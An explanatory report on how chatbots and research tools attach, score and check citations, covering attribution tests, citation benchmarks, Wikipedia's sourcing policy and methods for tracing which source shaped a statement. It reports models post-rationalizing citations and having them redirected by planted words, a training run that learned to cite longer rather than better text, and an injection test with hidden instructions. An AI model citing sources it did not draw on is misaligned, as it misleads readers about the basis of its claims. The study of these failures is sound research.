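# Removing unsourced content from AI answers: how citations are attached to generated text, checked and enforced

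## What a sourced sentence is, and what a request to remove the rest asks for

Many chatbots, AI search engines and automated research tools cite sources in their answers, using numbered markers or links that point to a web page, a report or a single passage. A reader can follow a citation to check the sentence it belongs to. However, some sentences have no citation, some cite a document that supports only part of what they state, and occasionally the cited document does not exist. A user who needs to rely on the answer may therefore ask the system to remove everything that lacks a good source.

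What a request to remove unsourced content means depends on what counts as having a source, and on facts about the text that readers can't learn from reading it. This report considers sourcing claim by claim, where a claim is one checkable statement of fact, usually a sentence or part of one.

### Memory and documents

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, generates text by repeatedly computing which word or word fragment is likely to come next and adding it. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a procedure compares the model's predictions with the words that actually come next in an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters slightly at each step. The trained model can then name the capital of Germany without opening any document. Researchers call the information it retains from training parametric knowledge; "model memory"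 is a plainer name.

Many documents mention Berlin, and all of them moved the same parameters a little, but ordinary training keeps no record of which document moved what. When the model later writes that Berlin is the capital, there is no record of its source to look up. If asked for a reference, a model without a search tool produces one the same way it produces any other text, by predicting what a reference on that subject would look like. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links or invented titles and authors. A citation to a document that does not exist is called a fabricated reference.

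The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program fetches documents that match the question, the system adds them to the model's prompt along with the question, and the model writes its answer, adding a marker such as "[2]" where it uses the second document. A research agent repeats this cycle many times on its own before it writes a long report. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) studies agents of this kind that analyse cryptocurrency markets. One question, such as how to adjust a two-currency portfolio for the next quarter, may trigger 10 to 20 calls to search engines, price databases and other tools.

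RAG gives the reader something to check, but it does not record where a sentence came from. The model computes each word from both the pasted documents and its parameters, and it predicts the marker "[2]" in the same way. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which the first document contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have answered from memory and then cited a document that happened to agree. The printed answer and its citation are identical in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the page alone whether the citation is faithful, meaning that it names the source the model actually drew on. The reader can still compare the sentence with the text it cites.

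### The attribution test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) gives the standard definition of that relation. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if the system supplies an identified piece of text with it and an ordinary reader would affirm, at a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to this text, ..." with the statement filled in.

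Rashkin and colleagues' running example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source paragraph gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age at the time. The claim still counts as supported, because a reader who can subtract will accept that, according to the paragraph, he was 25. Another example adds the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to support the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. Here the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues list such cases as hard to judge, and reasonable people will disagree about them.

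The test also needs a complete statement. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify, because nobody can tell who "he" is or when he was that age. Rashkin and colleagues have the judge first restore the full meaning from the surrounding conversation, then apply the "according to" question to the restored version. The judge also has to consider when a statement was made, since "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" became true only at a certain date. Deleting one sentence can therefore make another impossible to check. If the sentence that names Harrison is deleted, "He was 25 years old" loses the context that showed who "he" was.

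A sentence can pass this test and still be false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether statements are factual, and they leave the quality of the source to separate measures. If a source gives the wrong release date, a sentence that repeats that date passes. Wallat and colleagues likewise note that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation. Many true sentences also come without a source. "Sourced" means only that a given document supports the sentence, so a request to remove unsourced text applies to sentences without that support, whether or not they are true.

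### Counting support in an answer

The most widely used pair of scores for comparing whole answers comes from ALCE, a benchmark (a standard test set with scoring rules) that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Both scores treat each sentence as one claim.

Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, combined, support everything in it, and 0 otherwise. So two sources that each support half of a sentence can give it a score of 1.

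Citation precision is the share of citations that score 1. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". Gao and colleagues call a citation irrelevant when it cannot support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations still support it without that one. For example, if a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5, passage 2 scores 0 when it is insufficient alone and passages 4 and 5 together are sufficient. Two passages that each suffice alone both score 1, because people often cite more than they need, especially for medical advice.

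To illustrate both scores, suppose a user asks a chatbot about a speed limit in the fictional town of Marrowick and receives five sentences.

| | Sentence in the invented answer | Source it cites | What the source contains | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Marrowick lowered the limit on residential streets to 30 km/h in March 2023. | Official report of the town's transport department | The whole statement | 1 | 1 |
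| B | Injuries on those streets fell by 18% within a year because drivers slowed down. | A real police report | The 18% fall, but nothing about its cause | 0 | 0 |
| C | The council passed the measure by seven votes to four. | None (the statement is true) | – | 0 | – |
| D | In a later survey, 71% of residents approved of the change. | "Marrowick Residents' Survey 2024" | Nothing: no such report exists | 0 | 0 |
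| E | The town bought 140 new signs for the scheme. | An anonymous blog | The whole statement | 1 | 1 |

Two of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 2/5, or 40%. The answer contains four citations, and only those on A and E count, so citation precision is 2/4, or 50%.

B gets no precision credit, even though its source is real and relevant and supports the more important half of the sentence. ALCE gives that credit only when the whole sentence is fully supported. A rule that credited any citation contributing some support would put precision at 3/4. Precision figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies treat partial support the same way.

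The size of the unit matters as much. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a later method, ALiiCE, that splits sentences into smaller claims before scoring them. This splits B into two claims, a fall of 18% and a cause. The answer then has six claims, three of them supported, so recall rises from 40% to 50% even though the text is the same.

### Three readings of the request

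If the user now types "Remove everything that doesn't have a good source," the system could reasonably handle the five sentences in several ways.

It could cut every sentence that lacks a citation. This requires scanning for citation markers but not reading the sources, and it removes only C, the true sentence about the council vote. Recall over the remaining four sentences rises to 2/4, so the answer scores better even though it still contains its worst sentence, the one about a survey that never took place.

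It could cut every sentence that lacks support, which requires a person or program to open each cited document and compare it with the sentence that cites it. This would remove B, C and D and leave A and E. Deleting only "because drivers slowed down" would keep the rest of B, but that is rewriting, which a user who asked for deletions may not want.

Or the request could also mean that sources must be authoritative, as the word "good" suggests. The user has some standard in mind, perhaps official statistics or peer-reviewed research, and a source that meets it is admissible. An anonymous blog meets neither standard, so E is removed too and only A remains.

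Eswaran and colleagues make the same division in more technical terms when they break down the checking of long cited answers. They separate the share of claims that carry a citation, the accuracy of those citations, and whether the cited source was the correct one to rely on when several disagree. The last differs slightly from authority, because a respectable price database can still be the wrong source if its figure is a week old.

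Whichever reading the system follows, C is lost. How much other true material is lost depends on how the model wrote the answer. In ALCE, Gao and colleagues gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT "how" and "why" questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". In one condition the model wrote with five retrieved passages in view. In another it wrote from memory, and a separate program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers from memory covered more of the content of the reference answers (18.6% against 12.0%), but their citation recall was lower (15.5% against 51.1%). Deleting every sentence without full support would have removed about 85% of the text from the more informative answers. The models are old, the scores are all low, and a more persistent search would have found sources for some of the unsupported sentences. The mismatch does not depend on the model's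 age, though. Gao and colleagues found that text from memory was often correct but resembled none of the retrieved passages, which made it hard to match with a source afterwards.

Citation recall and precision don't measure how much supported content a deletion step removes. An answer cut down to sentence A scores perfectly on both. When Gao and colleagues returned the top search result as the answer on their own benchmark and cited that result as its source, the citation scores were almost perfect. To guard against this, they also score fluency and correctness. A deletion step likewise needs a second measure, such as retention, the share of properly supported claims that survive the cut. Deleting only unsupported sentences keeps both A and E, so retention is 100%. A filter that also deleted E would have 50% retention, despite its perfect citation scores.

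### Wikipedia's rule for unsourced text

Wikipedia's volunteer editors faced this problem before AI did, and they have well-documented rules for it. Under the site's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, the burden of proof lies with the editor who adds or restores a statement. That editor must cite a reliable source that "directly supports" the statement, which the policy defines as containing the information explicitly. This is stricter than the "according to" test, which lets a reader do some arithmetic. Once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, anyone who still wants the text removed must name a specific fault in it. In a chat, the model bears no responsibility for what it adds, so the burden of proof falls to the user or to a program the user trusts with it.

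The policy requires editors to provide a citation only for quotations, for anything that somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge, and for contentious material about living or recently dead people. For everything else, a reliable source only has to exist somewhere. The policy gives a different result for the Marrowick answer than any of the three readings. A stays, and B keeps its first half. C, a council vote that nobody doubts, may stay uncited until an editor challenges it. D goes, and so does E, because the policy largely excludes anonymous blogs.

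The policy lets editors judge when to remove an uncited statement. They may delete it at once, but the policy suggests first considering a "citation needed" tag to give others time to find a source, and encourages editors who think a source exists to add it themselves. A separate tag, "failed verification", marks a citation that does not support its sentence. The exception is contentious unsourced statements about living people, which editors should remove immediately, without tagging them or moving them to the discussion page. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wanted the same treatment for all "I heard it somewhere" material, writing in a 2006 message quoted in the policy's notes that "it should be removed, aggressively, unless it can be sourced."

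Editors still argue over how far to take this. In a thread on Wikipedia's verifiability talk page, *Verifiability/Archive 77*, one editor complains that an experienced, well-meaning colleague kept deleting statements nobody doubted because their "citation needed" tags had stood too long, without first looking for a source. These statements are like sentence C, except that a person removed them. The complainant concedes that a strict reading of the policy allows the deletions but objects that they don't help.

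Many Wikipedia articles also fall short of the written rule. As of September 2025, more than 550,000 articles in English carried at least one "citation needed" tag, according to *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026). Even claims with citations often lack support in the sources that anyone can open online. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) split the sentences of 1,485 biographies into small claims and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare them with those sources. About 27% of the claims had no support there. Some of them may rest on printed books or paywalled articles, which the policy expressly permits but the study could not check. A reader who deleted every claim that the openly available sources didn't support would still remove roughly a quarter of the cited claims in these biographies.

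Wikipedia has since adopted broader rules in response to machine-written text. On March 20, 2026 its editors banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, with some exceptions, because they said such text often breaks core content policies. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes editors overwhelmed by the number of cases. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that by August editors had made "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" a ground for speedy deletion. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content goes further and lets editors remove text without judging each claim. Once they have established that a contributor has a history of AI use, they may revert a series of that person's edits without reviewing them, even if this removes true and well-sourced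 sentences. The guideline keeps the old burden of proof in one provision, which allows any editor to restore the deleted text by taking responsibility for it and making sure that it complies with the rules.

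## How models attach citations while writing an answer

A chatbot's developers have to build citing into the way the model writes, and their methods differ mainly in what the model produces as its citation. This ranges from a number identifying a whole passage to an exact quotation. Shorter cited text leaves a reader less to search through when checking a claim, but it is more likely to omit part of the evidence.

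### Numbered passages

The simplest way to get numbered markers in a RAG answer is through the prompt alone, by numbering the retrieved passages and telling the model to cite them. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) describes this kind of generation as two alternating steps. The model first generates a statement from the question, the source text and everything it has written so far. It then generates the citation from all of that plus the new statement, so the claim is already fixed when the model picks a source for it.

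When a sentence in an answer cites "[7]", a program can easily confirm that the model was given at least seven passages. But the reader has to look through all of passage 7 to find out whether it supports the sentence.

The web search tools that OpenAI and Google offer to developers return even coarser citations, which point to whole web pages. Each OpenAI citation gives a page's address and title and marks the part of the answer that relies on it. OpenAI also supplies a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Google's *GroundingMetadata* reference page describes a similar scheme that links each segment of an answer to its sources. For models up to Gemini 2.0, Google also returned a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that a source supported the segment. From Gemini 2.5 onwards, the list of scores is empty, so developers can no longer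 use it to decide which sentences to cut.

### Verbatim quotations

A system can spare the reader this search by having the model quote the text that supports each claim. *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early example, GopherCite, a model trained with human feedback to back its answers with verbatim quotes from documents.

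A program can check a quote, but not a passage number, by searching the source for the same string of characters. If it finds no match, the model has altered or invented the quote. This check needs no judgement about meaning, but a match shows only that the source contains the words. In the Marrowick example, an accurate quote from the police report would still not support the part of sentence B about what caused the fall in injuries.

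### Choosing the evidence first

In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues reverse the order of writing and citing. Their system first selects short spans from the source documents, then writes the answer from them. It cites those spans as the evidence for each sentence.

For sentence B, such a system might select the line that reports the 18% fall and write a sentence from that line alone. This would make an added cause less likely, though the model could still add a plausible one from memory. The method also depends heavily on selecting the right spans. If the system misses a relevant one, the answer will either lack that information or include it without evidence.

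### Training a model to cite sentences

Prompting works poorly with small models. Chuang and colleagues report results on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents in which the model must cite individual sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a citation F1 score of 19.7 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 65.6. Citation F1 combines recall and precision and is low if either is low. The benchmark's recall measure gives some credit for partial support, so these scores aren't comparable with ALCE's.

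*LongCite* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, also describes a way to train models for the task. Existing language models build a training set, LongCite-45k, by generating questions and answers about long documents, finding the relevant chunks of text for each statement, and narrowing these down to the sentences that support it. Software numbers every sentence in a document, and a model trained on the set writes a range of sentence numbers, such as "[302-303]", after each statement. With this training, the Llama model's score rose from 19.7 to 72.0, above GPT-4o's. Its citations were also shorter, averaging 85 tokens (words or word fragments) compared with 220 for GPT-4o.

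The method has a practical drawback, which is that the training examples come from costly commercial models. Chuang and colleagues designed SelfCite to do without such examples when improving a model that can already cite. Instead, the model's own probabilities provide a score for each citation. Let C be the full source text, E the sentences that the model cited, and r the statement it wrote. The procedure makes two comparisons:

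- It removes E from the source text and measures how far the probability of writing r drops: log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E). A large drop indicates that the citation was necessary.
- It removes everything except E and measures how well the probability holds up: log p(r | E) − log p(r | C). A value near or above zero indicates that the citation was sufficient.

Adding the two cancels the term they share and leaves the reward:

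reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives r a probability of 0.40 with the full text, 0.05 without the cited sentences and 0.30 with only those sentences. The reward is then log(0.30/0.05), or about 1.8. If the model had cited irrelevant sentences instead, removing them would leave the probability at 0.40, and keeping only them might reduce it to 0.05. The reward would then be log(0.05/0.40), or about −2.1.

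Chuang and colleagues use the reward in two ways. The first leaves the model unchanged. For each statement in a finished answer, the model generates ten candidate citations, many of them duplicates, and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. In one example, the model had originally cited sentences 303, 305 and 306 of a government report for a statement about privacy law. The correct set, 302, 303 and 306, had a slightly higher reward, 0.578 compared with 0.547. The second way is to train the model on pairs of answers that differ only in their citations, so that it learns to prefer the improved citations to the original ones. The LongCite model they started with had a citation F1 of 73.8 in their own run. Choosing among candidates raised this to 77.5, training raised it to 77.9, and both together raised it to 79.1. The answers remained about as accurate as before.

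When the researchers did not match the lengths of the improved and rejected citations, the model learned to cite more text instead of better text, because the improved citations were slightly longer on average. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents, precision fell from 77.9 to 62.9, and average citation length across the benchmark rose from 84 to 153 tokens. To prevent this, the researchers padded the rejected citations with random nearby sentences until both versions were equally long, and precision rose to 82.3.

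The formula also works poorly for facts the model learned in training, and padding cannot fix this. If the model learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it will give that statement a high probability whichever sentences the software removes. All candidate citations then receive rewards close to zero, so the score barely distinguishes good citations from bad ones.

### Citations built into the interface

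A model may choose the right sentence to quote but miscopy it. In April 2024 Matt Yeung described a remedy called "deterministic quoting", which guarantees that quotations come verbatim from the source documents. The programmer Simon Willison considers it a great idea but says that building it takes sophisticated prompts and complex code.

Anthropic has offered this as a built-in feature since January 2025. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, a developer sends documents with a question, and the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. The model writes its answer and produces citations in a compact internal format. Software converts these citations into positions in the document and extracts the text at those positions. For a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the answer "the grass is green" comes with the first sentence and its position, characters 0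 to 20. For PDFs, the position is a page range.

In the May 2026 version of its documentation, Anthropic guarantees that citations "contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This rules out fabricated references within the feature, because the software can only return text that the developer supplied. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that every claim will have a citation. In an example that extracts named fields from a document, such as the colour of the grass, it tells developers to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because neither is guaranteed. Prompts that ask only for structured data may produce few or no citations.

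The model can read a document's title and any background notes the developer adds, but it can't cite them. It also can't cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text. A sentence based on any of these would have no citation, so a rule that deletes uncited text would remove it even if it were accurate.

Chuang and colleagues tested the feature in early 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. It had the highest overall score in their comparison, 81.3, but its precision was much higher than its recall (94.1 versus 61.9 on HotpotQA). Almost everything it cited was relevant, but the cited sentences often didn't support the whole statement.

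### Real quotes with incomplete support

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, found the same weakness in most of the newer models they tested. The Johns Hopkins University researchers built a question-answering system on four American clinical guidelines, covering the prevention of cardiovascular disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They used GPT-4o mini to write 222 questions, three about each of 74 subsections. Some ask for a fact, some describe a patient, and some ask how to discuss a treatment with a patient.

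DeepSeek V4 Flash selected the relevant guideline sections for each question, and all fourteen tested models answered from that same selection. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences. After each clinical claim, each tested model had to name the section it relied on and add a short verbatim quote.

Zhang and colleagues then checked every sentence that made a checkable clinical claim in three stages. A claim is "covered" if it has a citation. It passes the verbatim stage if at least one of its quotes appears in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting and for omissions marked with an ellipsis. In the last stage, DeepSeek V4 Flash is given only the question, the claim and its verbatim quotes, and judges whether the quotes support every point of the claim. The table shows the share of all claims that remain after each stage. Its last column adds claims for which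 a later search found the missing evidence.

| Model | Covered | Verbatim quote | Fully supported | Fully supported or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
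| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

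Eleven of the fourteen models attached a verbatim quote to at least 90% of their claims. The other three, all small, often failed to do this. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, and 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes didn't match the source.

Every quote Claude Opus 5 produced was copied exactly and passed the check. Of its 658 claims, 645 had a quote. The judge found that the quotes fully supported 244 of these claims, partly supported 399 and didn't support two. In a typical case, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The attached quote confirmed the drug, the dose and the purpose but didn't mention the 12th week. Of the 401 claims that their quotes didn't fully support, 347 included details missing from the quote, and 40 overstated the strength of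 a recommendation.

Part of the difference between models comes from the length of their claims, since a long claim has more details to support. Opus 5 used 35 words or more in 52% of its quoted claims, compared with 29% for GPT-5.4. Length doesn't explain the whole difference, because even among claims of fewer than 25 words, the judge found full support for 59% of Opus 5's and 81% of GPT-5.4's.

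The researchers then tested whether the guidelines supported the missing details. For each partly supported claim that contained an unsupported addition, they gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the claim and all the sections the answering model had read, and asked it to copy out a passage that supplied the missing part. A program checked that the passage was verbatim. For Opus 5, this method found passages for 316 of 345 claims, raising the share of claims that were supported from 37.1% to 85.1%.

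Much of Opus 5's low score therefore comes from quoting too little of the evidence, which was usually in the text it had been given. The recovery figure is probably somewhat too high, because the model that found a passage also decided whether it filled the gap, and the program checked only the wording. The test also can't show whether Opus 5 took the detail from that passage or knew it from training.

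A filter that used only the attached quotes to remove unsupported text would delete 414 of Opus 5's 658 claims. By the recovery test's count, the guidelines support 316 of those claims, about three in four. Looking for a better quote before deleting a claim would prevent most of these deletions.

The prompt also contributed to the problem by asking for a "SHORT" quote. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a quote that supports every point of the claim, the fully supported share rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, but GPT-4.1 mini's share fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because it cited fewer of its claims. Quotes became about a quarter longer on average.

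The percentages vary between runs and judges. Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeat runs, so the headline figure of 37.1% is the lowest of its three results. Another judge, Grok 4.3, gave every model lower scores, but Opus 5 remained far behind GPT-5.4. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers wrote the questions from the guidelines and knew that the guidelines contained the answers. Scores would probably be lower on questions that the documents only partly answer.

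### Right answers that point to the wrong place

Models can't quote verbatim when there is no text to copy, as with scanned pages, charts and other images. They can instead view an image of the page and give the coordinates of a box around the evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested how well 20 models do this. It uses 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging about 41 pages each. Nearly 30% of the essential evidence is in tables, images or equations.

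Software generated the questions and located the evidence for each one. It masked the elements of a page one at a time and had a strong model try to answer the question. If the model failed, the masked element counted as essential.

The main score, strict attributed accuracy, gives credit for a question only if both the answer and the citation are good. An automated judge must rate the answer at least 4 on a scale of 0 to 5. The citation qualifies if the judge rates its relevance at 4 or more, or if the model's boxes match at least 60% of the essential elements. A box matches if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. Because a high relevance rating is enough by itself, the score doesn't penalize a model that finds good evidence somewhere the researchers hadn't marked.

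| Model | Answer quality (0–100) | Answer and citation both good |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

GPT-5.4 gave the best answers of the 20 models, but only 59% of its responses combined a good answer with a good citation. Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well, but less than 20% of its responses did both. Qwen3-VL-235B was the best open model. Answer quality is an average rating and the combined score is a share of questions, so the difference between the two columns gives only a rough idea of how often a correct answer came with a wrong citation.

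When Ma and colleagues sorted the models' failures, they found that only 1% to 5% involved an imprecise box around the right evidence. Between 35% and 52% involved a citation to the wrong page or to the wrong element on the right page, and in the remainder the answer itself was wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources*, the Gemini 3 models found the correct page in more than 87% of cases, while Qwen3-VL-235B did so in just under 58%. Layout also affected scores. Models did best on academic papers, while even the leading ones scored only about 63 on newspapers and magazines.

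A reader who follows one of these misplaced citations may find a blank area or an unrelated paragraph and conclude that the answer has no basis. A program that checks only the cited box would find no support there and delete a correct statement whose evidence is elsewhere in the PDF.

Training can improve this skill too. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a score for each attempt, raised a small model's strict attributed accuracy from 22.4 to 33.8. The method needed no examples with the correct regions marked. Even after training, the model gave both a correct answer and a correct citation only about one time in three.

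## Whether the cited source is where the sentence came from

A cited passage can fully support a sentence that the model wrote without using the passage. Most citation scores measure only whether the passage supports the sentence.

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call an attribution corroborative if it names a source that supports a statement, and contributive if it names a source that caused the model to produce the statement. Either can occur without the other. For example, if a model misreads a police report and writes the wrong figure, it has used the report, but the report doesn't support the figure.

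Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term post-rationalization for writing a claim first and then attaching a source that seems to fit. In their Berlin example, a model answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree, so the citation is correct but unfaithful. If the model merely looks for the word "Berlin", it may instead cite a second document, which praises the city's nightlife, and then the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful.

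Faithful and post-rationalized citations look the same, so a test has to change the documents and check whether the answer or its citation changes. Wallat and colleagues suggest two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If a tester alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or base it on something else. If the tester adds irrelevant material elsewhere and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

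### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues turned the condition about irrelevant material into an experiment, often called a planting probe. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from a few retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from the answer and paste them into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the same question again, and the researchers check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

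They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. When they planted the words in a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents the model had marked as relevant but had not cited, and 55% for documents it had already cited for something else.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the probe on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

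Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original experiment lacked. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so they subtract the rate at which this happens:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the second term is zero because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The researchers had the model always choose its most likely next word, so it then repeats its original answer. For passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, it cited 79% to 90% after planting but 100% without planting, because the researchers had chosen these passages for being cited. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence whose words they had copied, the attributable rate was between 11% and 20%. Wallat and colleagues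 ran no such control, so their 55% may partly reflect the same selection effect.

The main results are for passages that the model retrieved but did not cite. The table shows the share of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage, for the base model and three search agents that other researchers trained from it.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
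| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The agents learned through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. No part of the reward depended on citations, so agents were not penalized for citing the wrong passage. None of the three agents had reliably lower rates than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse. Khan and Bhuyan had enough data to detect changes of about seven points, so they could have missed a smaller improvement.

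All four models are small by current standards, and the researchers gave each the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but it prevented the agents from searching, which they had been trained to do. The models also declined to answer between 15% and 52% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset, and the rates cover only the answers they gave.

A moved citation also has more than one possible explanation. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages, but they did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. A citation that doesn't move doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a model could answer from memory and still pick the best-matching passage every time. The rates therefore measure how easily a few copied words redirect a citation, not how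 many sentences came from memory.

Superficial features such as formatting also affect how many times a commercial model cites a page. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded the searches of an agent running on GPT-5.4 and found 113 pairs of pages in which both pages appeared to support the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair as continuous prose and again with headings and lists or tables, keeping the content the same. They then had the model write its answer again with each version, leaving the other search results unchanged. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average, while the competing page received about the same number in both cases. A page about passport validity, for example, had no citations as prose and three or four as structured text. The effect on whether the model cited the page at all was too uncertain to establish, and the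 experiment can't show which page the model relied on.

### Tracing a statement by removing text

SelfCite judges a citation by removing text and measuring how the probability of the statement changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the same idea to give every sentence in the supplied documents a score. Removing one sentence at a time would take as many runs as there are sentences, so their method removes many at once:

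1. Software creates versions of the supplied text, each with a random selection of sentences missing.
2. For each version, it computes the probability p that the model would write the original statement.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which sentences were present.

The linear model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was missing, b is a constant, d is the number of sentences, and the weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. The left side is the log-odds of the statement. It replaces the probability itself because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes it awkward to predict by addition.

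Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives the statement about Marrowick's 30 km/h limit a probability of 0.90 when the key sentence of the transport report is present and 0.20 when it is missing. The log-odds fall from 2.2 to −1.4, which gives the sentence a weight of about 3.6. For the statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany, removing the matching sentence might only lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.94, a weight of about 0.2. Low weights for all the sentences suggest that the model wrote the statement from memory.

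Most statements depend on only a few sentences, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a fitting procedure called LASSO, which pushes the weights of the others towards zero and reduces the number of runs needed. In an example about Antarctic weather, 32 random versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences, and two of them accounted for most of the effect. They tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Removing the sentences it ranked highest lowered the probability of the original statement at least as much as removing those that simpler methods chose. One simpler method, which ranks sentences by the model's attention weights (these govern how strongly each word draws on earlier ones), did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi.

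Unlike a search for supporting text, this method can find the sentence that a model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked Llama-3-8B's answers by giving the model the highest-scoring sentences and asking whether they justified its answer. The model distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones better with these sentences than with the whole text. In another test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the documents, and ContextCite ranked them as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

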